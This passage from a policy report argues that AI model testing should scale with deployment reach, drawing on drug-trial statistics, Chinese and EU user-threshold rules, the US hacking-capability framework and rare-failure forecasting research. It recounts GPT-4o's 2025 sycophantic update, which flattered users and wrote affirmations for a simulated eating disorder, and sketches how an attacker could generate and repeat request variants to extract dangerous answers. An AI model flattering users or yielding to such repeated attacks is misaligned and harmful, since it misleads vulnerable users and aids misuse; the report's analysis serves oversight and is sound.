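| II | 300 | 1% |
| III | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| IV | 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

If a company finds no cases of a harm in 300 people and then gives the drug to 3,000, the harm should affect at most about 30 of them (1 per cent of 3,000). The same limit applies to any tenfold increase after a clean result. Going from 3,000 trial patients to a million customers raises the limit to 1,000 people, so approval is the most dangerous step, and monitoring matters most just afterwards. The phase IV figure also assumes that somebody would notice every case, which the RotaShield reports suggest is optimistic.

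RotaTeq went through the whole sequence. It was in phase II when RotaShield's problems emerged, and regulators asked for more studies even after the 70,000-infant trial. Merck ran one with about 44,000 subjects, and US government agencies sponsored another with about 90,000. AI companies follow the same logic when they release a model to a small group first, though they can go from thousands of users to millions within days.

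### The square root of the number of patients

The standard calculations of trial size, for both benefits and harms, don't include the number of people who will eventually take the drug. A trial with a given chance of picking the wrong treatment is the same size whether 1,000 people have the disease or 10 million. Since the 1960s, some statisticians have argued that trial size should also depend on the "patient horizon", the number of people whose treatment the result will decide.

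Colton (1963), in *A Model for Selecting One of Two Medical Treatments*, considered a group of N patients and two treatments. Some of the patients take part in a trial, half on each treatment, and everyone else then gets whichever treatment did better. The only harm in the model is that some patients receive the worse treatment. A larger trial gives the worse treatment to more patients during the trial, but makes it less likely that everyone else will receive it afterwards.

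The best size follows from a short argument. A trial with n patients measures the difference between the treatments with a typical error proportional to 1/√n. The trial is likely to pick the wrong one only if the true difference is smaller than about that error. The chance that the difference is so small is itself roughly proportional to 1/√n, and so is the amount each patient then loses from the mistake. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss per future patient proportional to 1/n. For N future patients the loss is aN/n, where a is a constant, and if each trial patient costs c, then:

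total loss = aN/n + cn

The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

−aN/n² + c = 0

n = √(aN/c)

If one disease has a hundred times as many patients as another, the best trial for it is ten times as large. A wrong choice affects more people when the disease is more common, but each patient added to the trial reduces the expected loss by less than the one before.

Colton's exact formula gives the figures below if we assume the difference between two treatments is typically about a fifth of the variation between patients.

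| Patient horizon | Best trial size | Share of patients in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 160 | 16% |
| 100,000 | 2,160 | 2.2% |
| 10,000,000 | 22,300 | 0.22% |

The trial grows by a factor of 13 or 14 from the first row to the second, because the square root is only approximate for small populations, and by a factor of almost exactly ten from the second row to the third.

Other statisticians have reached the same result under more general conditions. Cheng, Su and Berry (2003), in *Choosing sample size for a clinical trial using decision analysis*, proved it for treatments that either succeed or fail. Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, extended it to many other kinds of outcome, and to cases where the number of patients before a better treatment arrives is unknown. One of their examples is a vaccine for Navajo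 children. About 5,400 were born each year, so a decision lasting 20 years would affect 108,000 children. The best trial would give the vaccine to 3,162 children and a placebo to 1,585.

Splitting a trial into stages lets it start smaller. Cheng and colleagues found that when researchers can use each stage's results to plan the next, the best first stage in a three-stage design grows only with the cube root of N. A hundred times as many patients would then justify a first stage less than five times as large, which is another argument for testing in phases.

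A trial also has fixed costs. *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial* included $1 million for setting one up, and in its example the best decision for a population of fewer than 3,000 patients was to approve a promising treatment without a trial. Above that, the best trial size grew with the square root of the population. The same calculation can therefore set both a threshold for testing and the amount of testing above it.

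The square-root result depends on having some idea beforehand of how much the treatments are likely to differ. Colton also worked out the most cautious choice for someone who had no idea, which was to put a third of all patients in the trial, or 3.3 million for a disease with 10 million patients. Another approach is to set a limit on the expected harm to each patient from a wrong choice. Trials designed this way can be much smaller than conventional ones, according to *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026). But because the limit is per patient, the size of the trial doesn't depend on the total number of patients.

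Drug regulators don't use the square-root rule, and Stallard and colleagues concede that hardly anyone has used this kind of calculation in practice. One obstacle is that a trial designed this way can have a much higher chance of approving a useless drug than regulators normally allow. In one of their examples, the chance is 39 per cent. The rule is still the clearest answer available to how testing effort should grow with deployment reach, provided its assumptions hold.

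### Which assumptions hold for AI models

The rule fits ordinary errors by AI models fairly well, because the harm grows with use and falls mostly on users or people in their care. If checking 10,000 sample conversations is right for a model with a million users, 100,000 would be right for an otherwise similar model with 100 million users.

Testing a model on sample conversations is also much cheaper than a drug trial and doesn't expose anyone to a bad treatment. In the formula, a cost per test that is a hundred times lower justifies ten times as many tests. Automated testing should therefore be far more extensive than testing by experts, whose time is expensive. Extensive testing is also necessary because even rare failures add up over a model's many conversations. If 3,000 realistic test conversations contain no dangerous advice, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or 100,000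 cases a day for a model with 100 million daily conversations.

The rule is less suitable when the harm falls on people who don't use the product. This can happen with drugs, since overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people, but it is central to the most serious risks from AI. If a hacker uses a model to help shut down a hospital, the patients may never have used the model. The relevant number is then how many people the hacker could harm, which may be millions even if the model has only a thousand users.

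The rule also assumes that total harm grows in proportion to the number of patients. Once a model has so many users that at least one is likely to attempt a catastrophic attack, a fixed amount for the damage such an attack could do should replace N in the formula, and the best amount of testing no longer grows with reach. A developer should do nearly all of this testing before the model has many users. Other harms could grow faster than the number of users. If most software companies relied on the same model to check their code, a flaw it missed could make many of them fail at once, leaving nobody to take over their work. If harm grew with the square of the number of users, testing should grow in proportion to the number itself.

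AI models also change after testing. A pill contains the same molecule years after its trial, but a developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or change its instructions within weeks. Each version therefore handles fewer conversations before the next replaces it. Suppose a developer expects a billion conversations a year, split equally among four versions. By the square-root rule, each version should get half as much testing as a single version lasting all year, so the total doubles. The developer could test less if results for one version applied to the next. The EU's Code of Practice uses this idea to ease requirements for similar models.

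Finally, the rule of three assumes that future cases resemble the ones in the trial. That assumption holds less well for AI models than for drugs, because some users look for ways to make a model dangerous and share what they find. If a model refuses 1,000 dangerous requests in a row, a tester can put its failure rate below 0.3 per cent for requests of that kind, but someone who then discovers a new way of asking may succeed nearly every time.

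## Rules triggered by user numbers in China and the European Union

China and the European Union both subject an AI service to closer scrutiny once it has enough users. China's rule applies to companion chatbots with at least 100,000 monthly users. The European threshold is 45 million monthly users. Legislators wrote the European rule with social networks and search engines in mind, but in August 2026 ChatGPT became the first chatbot subject to it. Neither rule requires more testing as the number of users grows further, whereas the square-root result from drug trials would call for ten times as much testing for a hundred times the users. China also has an older assessment for public AI services of any size, which specifies how many questions a model has to answer, as the European and American rules on general-purpose models do not.

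### China's fixed test for public services

Rules that China adopted in 2023 require a security assessment of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The rules set no minimum number of users or amount of training compute. DeepSeek's public chatbot therefore needs an assessment in China, even though the R1 model fell below both the European and the American compute thresholds.

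The details are in a technical document called TC260-003, which China's cybersecurity standards committee released in February 2024. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes it as the standard for the assessment that the 2023 rules require. Providers submit the results when they register a service with the authorities. The English translation, CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), gives minimum quantities for each test:

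| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The 31 risks include bias, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement, and answers about Chinese politics and history that the authorities consider unacceptable. A model that refused every question would fail the last test in the table.

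A sample of 1,000 questions is big enough to separate most models just above a 90 per cent pass mark from those just below it. A model that gives acceptable answers 92 per cent of the time will pass in about 99 attempts out of 100, while one at 88 per cent will pass in about 3. But a model can pass with 100 harmful answers out of 1,000. The questions are meant to provoke such answers, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower, though the test doesn't measure how much lower. The required sample is also the same whether the chatbot handles 10,000 requests a day or 100 million.

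A national standard based on this document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. According to the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), it keeps the 31 risks and the 90 per cent pass mark and suggests retesting a model after each update. The minimum size of the question bank also remains 2,000 questions, according to the technology company Tech Jacks Solutions. The standard is formally only a recommendation, although its drafters intended it to support registration and testing. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete intensely and replace their models quickly.

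The 2024 document also tells providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no separate test for any of these dangers. China's fixed quantities therefore apply mostly to what a chatbot says to the public, where the number of users matters most.

### Companion services

Someone who treats a chatbot as a friend or partner may come to depend on it, or confide in it during a crisis. In December 2025 Chinese regulators published draft rules for such services. The draft, reproduced by the news site Huanqiu, required a safety assessment once a service had 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The final rules, published in April 2026 and in effect from 15 July, kept both numbers, according to a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

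Whatever their user numbers, providers must also make an assessment when they launch a service or add companion features to an existing one, when new technology changes the service substantially, and when there is a risk to national security or the public interest. The authorities can order one at any other time. A small service therefore has to assess itself at launch and again if it grows past the user threshold.

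The assessment concentrates on how the service treats its users. Providers must report how well they recognise and respond to people in extreme distress, how they protect children and the elderly, how they handle complaints, and what they have done about serious safety problems. They must also report the number of users, their ages and how long they spend on the service. These figures can show that the audience has changed since launch, for example if a chatbot that its developer tested on adults has become popular with fourteen-year-olds.

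Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't involve continuing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), another law firm's guide. That exemption could be hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because the same person may use it both for spreadsheets and for comfort.

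Provincial officials review the assessment reports every year and can order a provider to repeat an inadequate assessment. Fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation has endangered someone's life or health. But officials can order a provider to stop the service in serious cases, and app stores must check that the provider has done its assessment before they list an app. For most companies, losing access to the app stores would be a much greater threat than the fine.

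The main weakness is that the rules set no higher user threshold after the first. A service that grows from 100,000 to 100 million monthly users faces no additional assessment because of that growth. The rules do require providers to match their staff and technical measures for managing content to the size of the service and the kind of people who use it. However, this requirement sets no number and covers daily safeguards, not the amount of testing.

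### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population according to TechRadar. Companies report their own numbers, and the European Commission then designates the services over the threshold. Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, by contrast, user numbers are only one of several criteria the Commission weighs.

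The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It will have to assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT spreads illegal content or harms children, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections or public security. The website AESOP Academy (2026) lists annual risk assessments and external audits among the duties. Article 34 of the DSA also requires a company to assess these risks before it introduces a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them.

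The designation took a long time. In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT's search feature had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, nearly three times the threshold, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). The Commission then had to decide whether a service that writes its own answers, instead of listing links, counts as a search engine. It concluded that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that counts as one. By then the reported average had risen to 159 million for the six months to March 2026, according to The Next Web. If OpenAI takes all the time it has been given, its first assessment will come about 15 months after it disclosed that it was over the threshold.

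Some of that delay came from the legal question, which the Commission will not have to answer from scratch for the next chatbot. But averaging user numbers over six months and then allowing four months to comply will always take most of a year. That may be acceptable for a social network that grows steadily, but it is slow for an AI service whose developer may replace the underlying model several times in the same period.

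The DSA also counts the users of a service, not of the model behind it. If a hundred companies built apps on the same model and each had a million European users, the model could reach up to 100 million people without any app approaching the threshold. Each company might test its own app, but the law would not require anyone to look for a fault common to all the apps. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission has supervised ChatGPT for some months.

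### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-documented failure at OpenAI shows the kind of harm that rules based on reach could address, and also why more testing would not necessarily have prevented it. GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT. On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to it, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

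OpenAI described its testing in unusual detail in a post-mortem, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). (Sycophancy is the usual term for this kind of flattery.) Before the release, the company had run four kinds of check:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality generally gave good results.
- Safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
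- Experienced staff talked to the model at length, and some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version, and they seemed to like it.

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, although it had researchers working on related problems. The company gave good quantitative results more weight than the unease of a few testers.

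The cause was probably a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them trained the model with a reward for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. People often approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. The A/B test relied partly on the same ratings, so it was likely to favour flattery too.

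A larger A/B test would not have helped. Flattery was common in the new version, so a few hundred conversations would have been enough to find it if someone had been measuring it. Testing the model on ten times as many people would only have shown more precisely that they liked it. A rule that tied the number of trials to the number of users would have made OpenAI collect more of this data without requiring it to measure flattery.

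Reach still determined how much harm the mistake could do. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It has not said how many of them received the update, and some would not have opened ChatGPT on those days. OpenAI saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The faulty version was therefore in wide use for three to five days.

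After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and block releases over behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, even if other results looked good. It promised to give its expert testers' judgement more weight, and planned an "alpha" phase for users who wanted to try some models early. It also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even subtle updates.

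Rules based on training compute or capability would probably not have caught this update, because it came from further training of an existing model and the problem was the model's manner rather than a new ability. The DSA is better suited to such cases because it covers mental well-being, but it might not have required an assessment in time. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, and would probably not have judged it likely to have a "critical impact". It would then not have had to assess the fault until the next yearly assessment. A rule for services with this many users would work better if it required a short standard test of behaviour before every update, whatever the developer expected.

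### Rare failures at a billion requests a day

The size of the test does matter for faults that occur only once in millions of conversations. If a model that answers a billion requests a day gives 3,000 acceptable answers and no failures in a test, then by the rule of three it could still fail up to a million times a day. To be 95 per cent confident of less than one failure a day, testers would need 3 billion acceptable answers and no failures, which is as many answers as the model gives all its users in three days.

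In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to learn more from a smaller test. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they used its Claude models. Testers usually ask a model each question once and record whether the answer was harmful, which would almost always miss a harmful answer that has a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that each question would produce a harmful answer, either by asking it many times or by calculating the probability from the model.

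The danger comes mainly from the few questions with the highest probabilities. A larger collection of questions will tend to include worse ones, and the researchers found that this increase follows a pattern. Let p be the probability that only one question in n reaches or exceeds. Then, for large n:

−log p = C × n^(−k)

The researchers estimated the constants C and k from the ten most dangerous questions in the test. Each tenfold increase in n reduces −log p by the same proportion. For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, one question in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. In base-10 logarithms, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, so each further tenfold increase in n should also reduce it by a third.

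| Number of questions | −log p | Expected probability for the worst question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

The first two rows are test results and the others are forecasts. A developer who saw only the test would probably have recorded no harmful answers. With the forecasts, the developer could expect a million users' questions to include one that produces a harmful answer about once in 15 attempts.

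To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the questions and compared them with the results on sets of 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 per cent of the time. Across all test sizes, forecasts were that close 72 per cent of the time. Their method, which fitted only the worst questions, underestimated the danger 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the questions.

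Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because calculating it takes little compute. The researchers also ran a smaller, more realistic version in which they sampled at least 100 complete answers to each question and looked for a telltale word, such as the name of a key ingredient. In that version, they correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether the worst question would succeed in more than half of attempts. Their forecasts were also fairly accurate when they varied a model's standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

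An error of a factor of ten is large by most standards, but it is small compared with the uncertainty left by the rule of three, which gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. That limit can be thousands of times too high. The forecasts also showed that even when no single question was likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success could become high, because many small probabilities add up.

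The method has been tested on deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test. Forecasting a billion requests from 1,000 questions would raise that ratio to a million. To stay within the tested range, a developer would need a million questions. At 100 answers each, that is 100 million answers, a thirtieth of what the rule of three requires. The developer could reduce that number further by stopping early on questions that look harmless, as Jones and colleagues suggest. But to keep the ratio of deployment to test fixed, the test has to grow in proportion to the number of requests.

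A more serious limit is that the forecasts assume users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers. The researchers suggest drawing test questions from past use or from a small trial with real users, but they concede that attackers adapt and people find new uses for a model. For example, OpenAI said that when it released the GPT-4o update, many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year before, and that its tests had not kept up.

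### Testing before the number of users is known

Developers learn a new model's reach only after release, but products that already have an audience, as ChatGPT did before the GPT-4o update, account for most reach. A forecast of a new product's users can also be quite wrong without doing much damage if testing follows the square-root rule. A developer that expects 1 million users and gets 4 million will have done half the testing it should have, whereas it would have done a quarter if the requirement were proportional to users.

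Developers would have a reason to forecast low, however, so a regulator could turn the forecast into a limit. A company that tested its service for up to 1 million users would have to do more testing before it admitted more, just as a drug company has to finish one trial phase before starting a larger one. The limit is easy to enforce for a hosted service because the company can close registration. It would also avoid the long wait under the DSA, where the duties begin only after a service has passed the threshold.

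Staged release works in a similar way for updates. If a developer first sends 1 per cent of a billion daily requests to a new version, that version handles 10 million real requests in a day. If none of them produces a particular failure, the rule of three implies at most 300 such failures a day after full release, compared with up to a million after 3,000 clean tests. The delay would be modest. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks, so even a three-week staged release would leave each version in full use for most of its life.

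The figure of 300 assumes that the developer would notice every failure. Nobody can read 10 million conversations a day, so another model has to do most of the checking. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, staff would have 1,000 false alarms to review each day. Early users also have to resemble later ones. Volunteers for an "alpha" phase are likely to be enthusiasts, and their conversations may reveal little about how a model treats someone who is lonely or unwell. As OpenAI's A/B test showed, a small release falsely reassures the developer if it measures only whether users are pleased.

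These problems are a reason to add different kinds of tests at each stage, as well as more tests. Before any release, a developer can run automated tests and have experts try the model. With the first 1 per cent of users, reviewers can check conversations for common faults such as flattery, judging them independently of users' ratings. At 10 per cent, the developer can search for rarer failures and compare them with its forecasts. After full release, it can keep repeating the forecast on current conversations. Jones and colleagues propose this as a way to estimate how much longer a model can stay in use at low risk. A regulator could require a new assessment each time the number of users grew tenfold. A service that grew from 100,000 to 100 million users would then face three more assessments, whereas the Chinese rules set none.

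### Open-weight models and lone attackers

Staged release is impossible for an open-weight model, because the developer can't limit the use of private copies. The Chinese and European rules partly avoid this problem by regulating whoever runs a service. A company that builds a companion app on a downloaded model has to assess the app and report its user numbers like any other provider. In China, TC260-003 also requires a company that builds a public service on someone else's model to use a registered one.

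When people run a model on their own computers, the developer can't add tests as the number of users grows, so it makes sense to treat publication as the final stage and do all the testing beforehand. But most open-weight models never become popular, and a student who publishes a slightly modified version of an existing model can't pay for tests designed for millions of users. Regulators could reasonably exempt modifications that leave the model's behaviour and safeguards nearly unchanged, provided someone has tested the original.

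The objection that severe misuse needs only one user is harder to answer, because that user could have access during the first stage of even a careful release.

The forecasting method still helps if testers count attempts instead of users. One person could use a program to write 100,000 variations of a dangerous request and send them to a model. In the example above, the most effective variation would have a 1.7 per cent chance of working each time, so an attacker who found it and repeated it 200 times would have a 97 per cent chance of getting an answer. The number of attempts testers should allow for depends on what an attacker could afford and how soon the developer would block the account, which it can't do if the attacker runs an open-weight model.

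## The US government's test of hacking ability as the trigger

Severe misuse needs only one skilled attacker, so a regulator concerned about it has to look at what a model can do. The US government has started to do this for hacking. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, a model's result on a secret hacking test determines whether the government wants to examine it before release. The order does not use training compute, user numbers or company size as criteria. A Senate bill would make a similar system compulsory and extend it to other dangers.

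### Executive Order 14409

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to complete two tasks. One was to create a "classified benchmarking process" that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's main electronic intelligence agency, makes the decision after consulting other officials.

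The other task was to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers can also help the government choose these partners, which get the model early, so the public may have to wait longer than 30 days. The partners can use the time before public release to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, which makes the delay useful even if the government's tests lead to no changes in the model.

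The order sets a trigger for testing but does not specify how much testing to do. It allows up to 30 calendar days of access to a model. That is at most about 21 business days, close to the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice gives as an example, but the period can be shorter, and access does not guarantee testing. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a colleague warns that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them.

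### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their deadline, and an official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The benchmarks and the threshold are classified. The White House showed a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic but has kept it private, although the framework itself is unclassified, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

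Outsiders have had little success in obtaining the framework. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers had mostly been left out of the previews. A lawsuit by the campaign group Protect Democracy produced 132 pages of government records, nearly all of them blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the framework was still unpublished by mid-October and it was unclear which models it covered. The White House does not appear to have released it since.

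The results may be secret too. In June Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing centre, to stop publishing its findings (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

Reports differ on whether the framework covers open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said it would not, and Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) also reported that the White House had told developers this. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) described a narrower exemption, a clause saying that nothing in the framework restricts open models once they are released. That would still allow the government to test them beforehand.

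Fully exempting open models would make little sense. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models don't yet match the best American ones. If so, open models should score below the threshold and need no special rule. The exemption would matter only once an open model became good enough at hacking to be covered, which is when testing before release is most valuable. The NSA can download a published model and test it without anyone's permission, but by then attackers can download it too.

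### How voluntary the system is

By its own terms, the order creates no mandatory licence or approval, but a developer can't opt out of the label. In Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, said that the NSA decides whether a model is covered "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", but that developers can still refuse to hand over access. In practice the NSA can label only the models it can access, which before release usually means those whose developers have cooperated.

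Companies also have reasons to cooperate that aren't in the order. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that in late June OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the administration's request, and that hours later Anthropic announced the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) therefore calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

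That is a fair description of the largest American companies, which have a lot to lose from a quarrel with the government, but it fits small or foreign developers much less well. The system is therefore likely to miss some of the efficient models that a capability trigger is meant to catch, because their developers never take part.

### Senator Warner's bill

The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July, would make access compulsory. It would cover any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the national economy, or public health or safety, so it goes well beyond hacking. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, with members from government, industry and elsewhere, would develop and periodically revise the tests that show which abilities count.

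At least 21 days before releasing a covered model, the developer would have to give the NSA access to it, including the parameters and the software needed to run it. The NSA could then study the model on its own machines without interference from the developer. It would also have to protect the files, since a collection of the most capable models would be a target for theft. Companies that operate power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure could test the model against their own systems in a secure test-bed before release.

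The NSA could not stop the release. It would share guidance, but the developer could ignore it. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the bill doesn't require developers to wait for the tests to finish before releasing a model, or provide a way to settle disputes over the results. If the NSA discovered on day 20 that a model could shut down a water company, the developer could still release it on day 21.

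A developer that skipped the access requirement would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the NSA's guidance. Over a year, the minimum fine comes to $36.5 million, or about 2 per cent of the average annual revenue of a company at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's top tier. The stronger sanction is that, to avoid the fine, the developer must withdraw the model and give the NSA access within seven days of a warning. So the government could force a model off the market because the developer hadn't submitted it, but not because it was dangerous. Withdrawal would achieve little for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

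The phrase "could be modified to exhibit" covers abilities that a model lacks when its developer supplies it but could gain later. Turning DeepSeek's V3 into R1, which is far better at mathematics, would have cost about $294,000 at the chip rental price that DeepSeek assumed. If hacking ability could have been improved as much for a similar cost, testing V3 alone would have understated the risk.

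But the phrase sets no limit on the cost of modification. With enough money, someone could modify almost any large model to do something dangerous. The board could fix this by stating a budget. A rule about mathematics would have covered V3 if the budget were $1 million, but not if it were $100,000. The right figure depends on who might misuse the model, and it should fall over time as training gets cheaper.

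AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) recorded the bill's introduction with no cosponsors. King & Spalding thought it was unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended.

### The case for a capability trigger

The main premise is that a capability test measures the danger more directly than compute does. Compute is three links away from risk, and in the earlier illustration a correlation of 0.8 at each link left only about 0.5 overall. Starting from capability removes two of those links but adds one, because a test score measures real ability imperfectly. If the correlation at that link is also 0.8, the correlation between score and risk is 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8), which is better than 0.5 but still far from perfect.

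How much risk a capability creates depends partly on defences. A model that can find flaws in old hospital software becomes less dangerous once the hospitals have fixed those flaws. A hacking threshold may therefore need to rise as defences improve, or fall if attackers find new uses for a modest ability. The order allows for such changes because it directs the agencies to maintain the benchmark as well as create it.

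A second premise is that dangerous models can be small or cheap to train. R1 is an example, at least for reasoning. A capability trigger would treat the three imaginary companies the same because their models are equally capable, while the FRONTIER Act would treat them in three different ways.

The argument also assumes that some large models are harmless enough to leave alone. For example, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP to handle customer service calls in 60 languages would start in the EU's systemic-risk class, and its developer would have to argue that it doesn't belong there. Under the American order, a low score on the hacking test would be enough to exempt it. This is the argument's weakest premise, because a low score can also mean that the testers did a poor job of eliciting what the model can do.

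Finally, a capability threshold doesn't go out of date when algorithms improve. If developers learn to train a model that is skilled at hacking with a tenth of the compute, the model still reaches the threshold. But the number of covered models will grow, as it does under a fixed compute threshold. If only three companies can build a model with a given ability this year, thirty may be able to in a few years.

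### A secret threshold

A developer that doesn't know where the threshold is can't predict whether it will face a month's delay. Large companies can wait out the delay or ask their contacts in government, but a startup may have promised customers a launch date. A developer that gets a surprising result also can't tell whether the testers made a mistake.

Some of the secrecy is justified. If developers knew the exact tasks, they could train a model to fail them. A good test might also use unrepaired software flaws, and publishing those would help attackers. But these reasons only justify hiding the tasks. The government could still publish what the test measures and what result counts, as schools publish a syllabus and pass mark while keeping exam questions secret. For example, it could say that a model is covered if it can break into a typical small company's network without human help, without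 revealing the test network.

Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes a compromise in which officials would keep their red-teaming benchmarks classified but publish a simpler screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers could tell whether to expect a review. This would solve most of developers' planning problem.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for the classified tests and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Outside review seems worth the extra time, because developers cannot see the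 test and so cannot check it themselves.

### Testing a model to find out whether it needs testing

Capability triggers alone face the objection that they look circular, because someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether it has to be tested. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, a newsletter article, argues similarly that because the order's benchmark is classified, a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by engaging with the government.

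Warner's bill has a harsher version of the same problem. Developers must hand over a covered model 21 days before release, even if they didn't know it was covered, but the bill doesn't require them to run the board's tests. Careful developers would test every model to be safe, while careless ones might skip the tests and hope nobody noticed.

The circularity is a practical problem, not a logical contradiction. If it takes a full evaluation to decide whether a model needs a full evaluation, the trigger saves no work. Doctors also don't know who has a disease before they test for it, so they screen people by giving everyone a simple test and giving a more thorough one only to the few whose results look worrying.

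A regulator could do the same by requiring a short automated hacking test for every new model and a full evaluation for those that score above some level. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, has already said the agency wants "access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

### What a screen would miss

A screen's usefulness depends on what share of dangerous models it misses and what share of harmless ones it flags. Nobody has published these rates for a hacking screen, so the following numbers are assumptions.

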